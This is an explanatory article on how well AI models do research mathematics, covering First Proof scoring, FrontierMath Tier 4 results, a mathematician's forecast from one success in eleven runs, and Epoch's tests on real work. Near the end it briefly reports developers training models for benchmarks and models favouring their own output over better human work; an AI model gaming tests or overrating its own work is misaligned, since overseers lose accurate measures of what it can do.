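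Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. This resembles a pass@4 score, but with four different systems instead of four runs of one, and with referees deciding which solutions passed. The referees' verdicts still left some ambiguity. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, credits the best system with six problems, while Howlett gives six or seven because some solutions were borderline. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports into a test for AI checkers and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed.

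The computing bills were modest compared with the cost of that much expert time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while the most expensive system cost $4,799. Running one system on a geometry problem cost $951, and none of the four systems made substantial progress on that problem.

#### Charging for wrong answers

FrontierMath does not penalise guessing, but First Proof began penalising it in its third round, in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and that a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A blank scored zero, as did a partial result that the system labelled as partial. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

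If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5.4's eleven attempts at Naskręcki's problem would score −9 in total, worse than the zero it would get for leaving all eleven blank. Under this rule, a system should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. To do that, it must be able to judge how likely its answer is to be right, an ability GPT-5.4 lacked.

One system in the third round, Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems. Three of the five it did submit were correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so the answers Siege chose to submit were no more reliable than Astra's.

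The top system was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls AI models many times and has them check one another's work) built mainly on GPT-6 Astra. It solved nine problems, two more than Astra alone. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra alone cost $36, a difference of about fifty times. The comparison shows that automatic checking can now do some of the work of separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but the thirty reviewers were still needed to confirm that nine were correct.

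### When one success in eleven is useful

Some answers are hard to find and easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. On a problem like that, a model that succeeds once in eleven tries is nearly as good as one that always succeeds. It costs eleven times as much to run, but people can quickly reject the ten wrong answers.

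Formal proofs make some research mathematics work this way, because people only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom used the proof checker Lean to test five AI models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). That success rate is low, but the test cost at most about $10,000 per solved problem, and no mathematician had to read the 66 failures.

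The success rate of OpenAI's mass release in October 2026 happens to be close to GPT-5.4's one in eleven. According to Leech and colleagues, the company's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. Nobody called that unreliable, because people didn't see the failures and the successes were valuable. Checking was still only partly automatic. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

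GPT-5.4's solution to Naskręcki's problem came without a formal proof, and there is no known quick test for the integer. A mathematician without the reference answer would have to read the solutions. If each took a day and a half, as at First Proof, all eleven would take around 17 working days, or about nine if the mathematician set aside the zeros and the guesses. Naskręcki estimates that finding an approach without the model would take at least a month, so reading the solutions might still save time. But at a success rate of 1%, which is also compatible with the eleven runs, the mathematician would have to read about a hundred solutions on average to reach a correct one. That would take 150 working days, and it would probably be quicker to solve the problem without the model.

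## Whether a rare success foretells regular ones

A model that solves a problem once in eleven tries is of limited use to someone who has to pick out the right answer. Naskręcki expected this to change soon. In the X post accompanying his report, he treated the single success as evidence that GPT-5.4's reasoning was still weak, but also as an early sign of much better models.

### The "early birds" argument

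Naskręcki observed that the model tried a slightly different tactic in each run but reached the critical conclusion only once. In the post, which Garry's List reproduces, he infers from this that the reasoning of language models is still "fragile". He writes that a solution to a very complicated problem may mark only the frontier of current progress, not something the model can do in every run.

His second premise, drawn from experience, is that such "early birds" indicate "a radical change in quality" in the coming iterations. He must mean new models, because further runs of GPT-5.4 would be no better than the first eleven. He concludes that GPT-5.4's successors will be much stronger, but admits that nobody knows how things will scale and that a huge pool of questions is still out of reach.

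One can consistently call a model fragile and expect the next one to be robust. The forecast could mean that later models will regularly solve this particular problem, or that they will be far better at research mathematics in general. One success is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

Epoch AI similarly argued in October 2025 that if current models can produce the right ideas for a problem at all, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. Epoch added that this holds only where random guessing scores about zero, as on FrontierMath.

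Naskręcki gives no examples of past early birds, which makes his second premise hard to assess. People are also likely to remember a first success that others followed and forget one that no later model repeated.

### Why small improvements could have a large effect

The arithmetic behind the last-mile problem also shows how he could be right. If a model has an independent chance q of getting each of seven steps right, its chance of solving the whole problem is q⁷. The table also includes a ten-step problem for comparison.

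| Chance of getting each step right (q) | All seven steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.71 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 48% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 90% |

A model that succeeds once in eleven tries would have a q, the chance of getting each step right, of about 0.71. If its successor failed at 10% of the steps instead of 29%, it would solve the problem about half the time without needing any new kind of ability. Even if GPT-5.4's true success rate were 1%, q would be about 0.52, so the model would still get each step right slightly more than half the time.

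The steps are not really independent, though. If they were, and GPT-5.4 completed each one as often as in Naskręcki's table, a complete solution would turn up about once in 93,000 runs, not once in eleven.

Suppose a solution takes seven steps, and the model gets six of them right 98% of the time each, but the seventh requires a difficult idea. If its overall success rate is 9%, it must find that idea about 10% of the time. Making the other six steps perfect would then raise the success rate only from 9% to 10%. To do much better, a model would have to find the idea more often, and the formula gives no reason to expect a sudden improvement there.

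Naskręcki's remark that one critical conclusion "enabled the entire solution" fits this second picture better, but the failed runs left several steps incomplete, which fits it less well. The problem probably requires both one or two hard ideas and a good deal of ordinary work that can also go wrong.

### What happened on Tier 4

Epoch AI's count of the Tier 4 problems that any model has ever solved allows a rough test of the argument. When the tier launched in July 2025, models had solved three between them, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article. Those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. In autumn 2025, Epoch reported a record score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

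In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. Epoch AI reported that the model solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before, plus four new ones. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. It solved 18 problems, one of which Epoch AI described as new. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The next table compares how these models did on problems with and without an earlier success. Before the March tests, models had solved 18 of the 48 problems, and GPT-5.4 solved two more.

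| Model | Solved, of problems with an earlier success | Solved, of problems without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 11 of 13 (85%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 17 of 18 (94%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | at least 92% | at least 95% |

For Astra, an earlier success means a correct solution by March 2026. Epoch has not published Astra's results for each problem, but its score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the revised tier's 41 private problems. With only one miss, Astra's success rate must have been high in both groups.

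The first two rows support the modest version of Naskręcki's argument. In January, a problem that some model had already solved was about seven times as likely to be solved again as an unsolved problem was to be solved for the first time. In March, it was about 28 times as likely.

But some of the earlier successes may not have been rare, because the problems may have been easy enough for several models to solve regularly. Testing whether a rare success predicts regular ones would require separating the problems that a model solved once in ten or eleven runs from those it never solved, then running its successor several times on both groups. Epoch presumably has the data to start such a test from its extra runs of GPT-5.4 (xhigh). It could publish the number of successes for each problem under a code name, without revealing any mathematics.

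#### The unsolved problems fell too

By September, an earlier success no longer distinguished the problems a leading model could solve from those it could not. In March, at most 20 of the 41 remaining problems had an earlier success, so at least 21 did not. Within about six months, AI had solved all of those too. Some may have looked unsolved only because the problem or its reference answer was wrong. But even if all 12 problems that Epoch corrected in June were in this group, models had solved at least nine others.

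Astra solved the last one, a problem by Jay Pantone. Sina reports that Pantone found Astra's solution fairly close to his own, unlike the numerical shortcuts of earlier models. No rare early success preceded this one.

In an October 2025 article, Epoch AI suggested that a new model has become more reliable if it improves only on problems that some model has already solved, and that its abilities have grown if it solves many that no model had solved. By this standard, the change between March and September was largely a growth in ability, since at least half of the problems Astra solved were ones no model had solved in March.

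This fits Naskręcki's prediction of a radical change, but it doesn't show that his problem was useful for predicting one. The record had already risen from 13% to 38% in about half a year, so someone who had never heard of the eleven runs could have expected further large gains.

Early successes did not always become regular so quickly, either. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and Epoch expected a single model to reach 70% in the first half of 2026. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, still below the collective 57% from five months earlier. Errors in the benchmark probably lowered GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

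#### How much the changes to the test explain

Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI raised the token limit and corrected problems. After raising the limit, Epoch reran only some recent, high-performing models.

The revision alone cannot explain the jump from 38% to 97.6%. Even on the very generous assumption that GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven problems Epoch later removed and had really solved all 12 it later corrected, its score on the revised tier would be 30 out of 41, or 73%, ten problems behind Astra.

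The September figures also come from OpenAI, which gives each model's best score at any reasoning setting. OpenAI lists 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Sina gives 90.2%, a difference of one problem out of 41 that hardly affects the comparison.

### What became of Naskręcki's problem

Epoch AI has not named the problems it removed in the revision, so it is not publicly known whether Naskręcki's problem is still in the benchmark. Naskręcki wrote in March that it would remain, but the revision came three months later. It is also not publicly known which later models solved the problem, or how often.

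Epoch probably kept the problem, since it removed only seven of 50 and GPT-5.4 had matched the reference answer. If so, Astra very likely solved it, because it missed only one private problem in its reported score. But a score from a single run on each problem would not show whether Astra solves this one nine times in ten or only half the time. The most direct test of Naskręcki's forecast would be another eleven runs with a newer model, and no one has published any.

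### Beyond problems with known answers

Even a perfect score on Tier 4 would not show how well models do research. Tier 4 problems are already posed and have known answers, while researchers often struggle first to find a question that is interesting and possible to answer.

Success rates on open problems are often still low. Astra solved only 3% of the open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Leech and colleagues point out that the 9% success rate in OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 was also far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so these rates depend heavily on which problems a company chooses. If Naskręcki's argument is right, later models should do much better on the same open problems, but it is too early to know.

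First Proof's tests are closer to ordinary research than Tier 4 is, and each uses new problems. Between June and October 2026, the OpenAI model in the test went from five correct solutions out of ten to seven, according to First Proof. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the increase is some evidence of general improvement because no model had seen the problems before. Reviewers still found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

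#### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores can exaggerate a model's usefulness. Benchmark designers often want to track progress between models, so they don't compare the models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch therefore chose tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge human work. In October 2026, the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

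The test was repeated in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

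These were not mathematics tasks, so the results don't count against Naskręcki's prediction about problems like his. But they are a good reason not to treat a score near 100% on Tier 4 as proof that a model can do a researcher's job. Naskręcki came close to treating it that way in 2025, when he said that a model that saturated the benchmark would be "a truly good mathematician".

### Naskręcki's other forecasts

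In the same 2025 interview with Science in Poland, Naskręcki predicted that AI would take two to three years to solve most of the benchmark, which pointed to 2027 or 2028. Models passed the halfway mark between March and September 2026, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September, about 14 months after its launch. He was right about the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. In his March post, he wrote that progress had gone far beyond his expectations of the year before.

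Naskręcki also said in 2025 that no current model would work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He was using the hypothesis as an example of what AI could not do. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that little more than a year later, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. The proof came from a later model, so Naskręcki's statement was literally correct, but his example no longer held.

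The proof does not yet settle his underlying claim that AI cannot create new concepts. According to Geekweek, the proof contains 17 million lines of code that people do not fully understand, so it is hard to judge how new its ideas are. Alpöge also worked on the proof with the model. Two other researchers released a conventional 940-page proof at about the same time, after 12 years of work.

Naskręcki's private expectations may have been bolder than his public ones. In September 2026, he told Nauka w Polsce that he had bet colleagues a year earlier that the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion with a million-dollar prize, would be solved around July 2026. OpenAI announced a solution shortly before the interview, and he said he had won. He disclosed the bet publicly only after the announcement, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than the printed forecasts.

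His descriptions of AI changed a great deal over this period. In the abstract for his May talk, he wrote that models were highly effective at some types of reasoning and failed completely at others. By September, he described AI as a tool that was catching up with people in thinking. He called the Navier–Stokes solution a victory for people working with machines, but said that people still understood the proof poorly and that mathematicians might spend years analyzing it.
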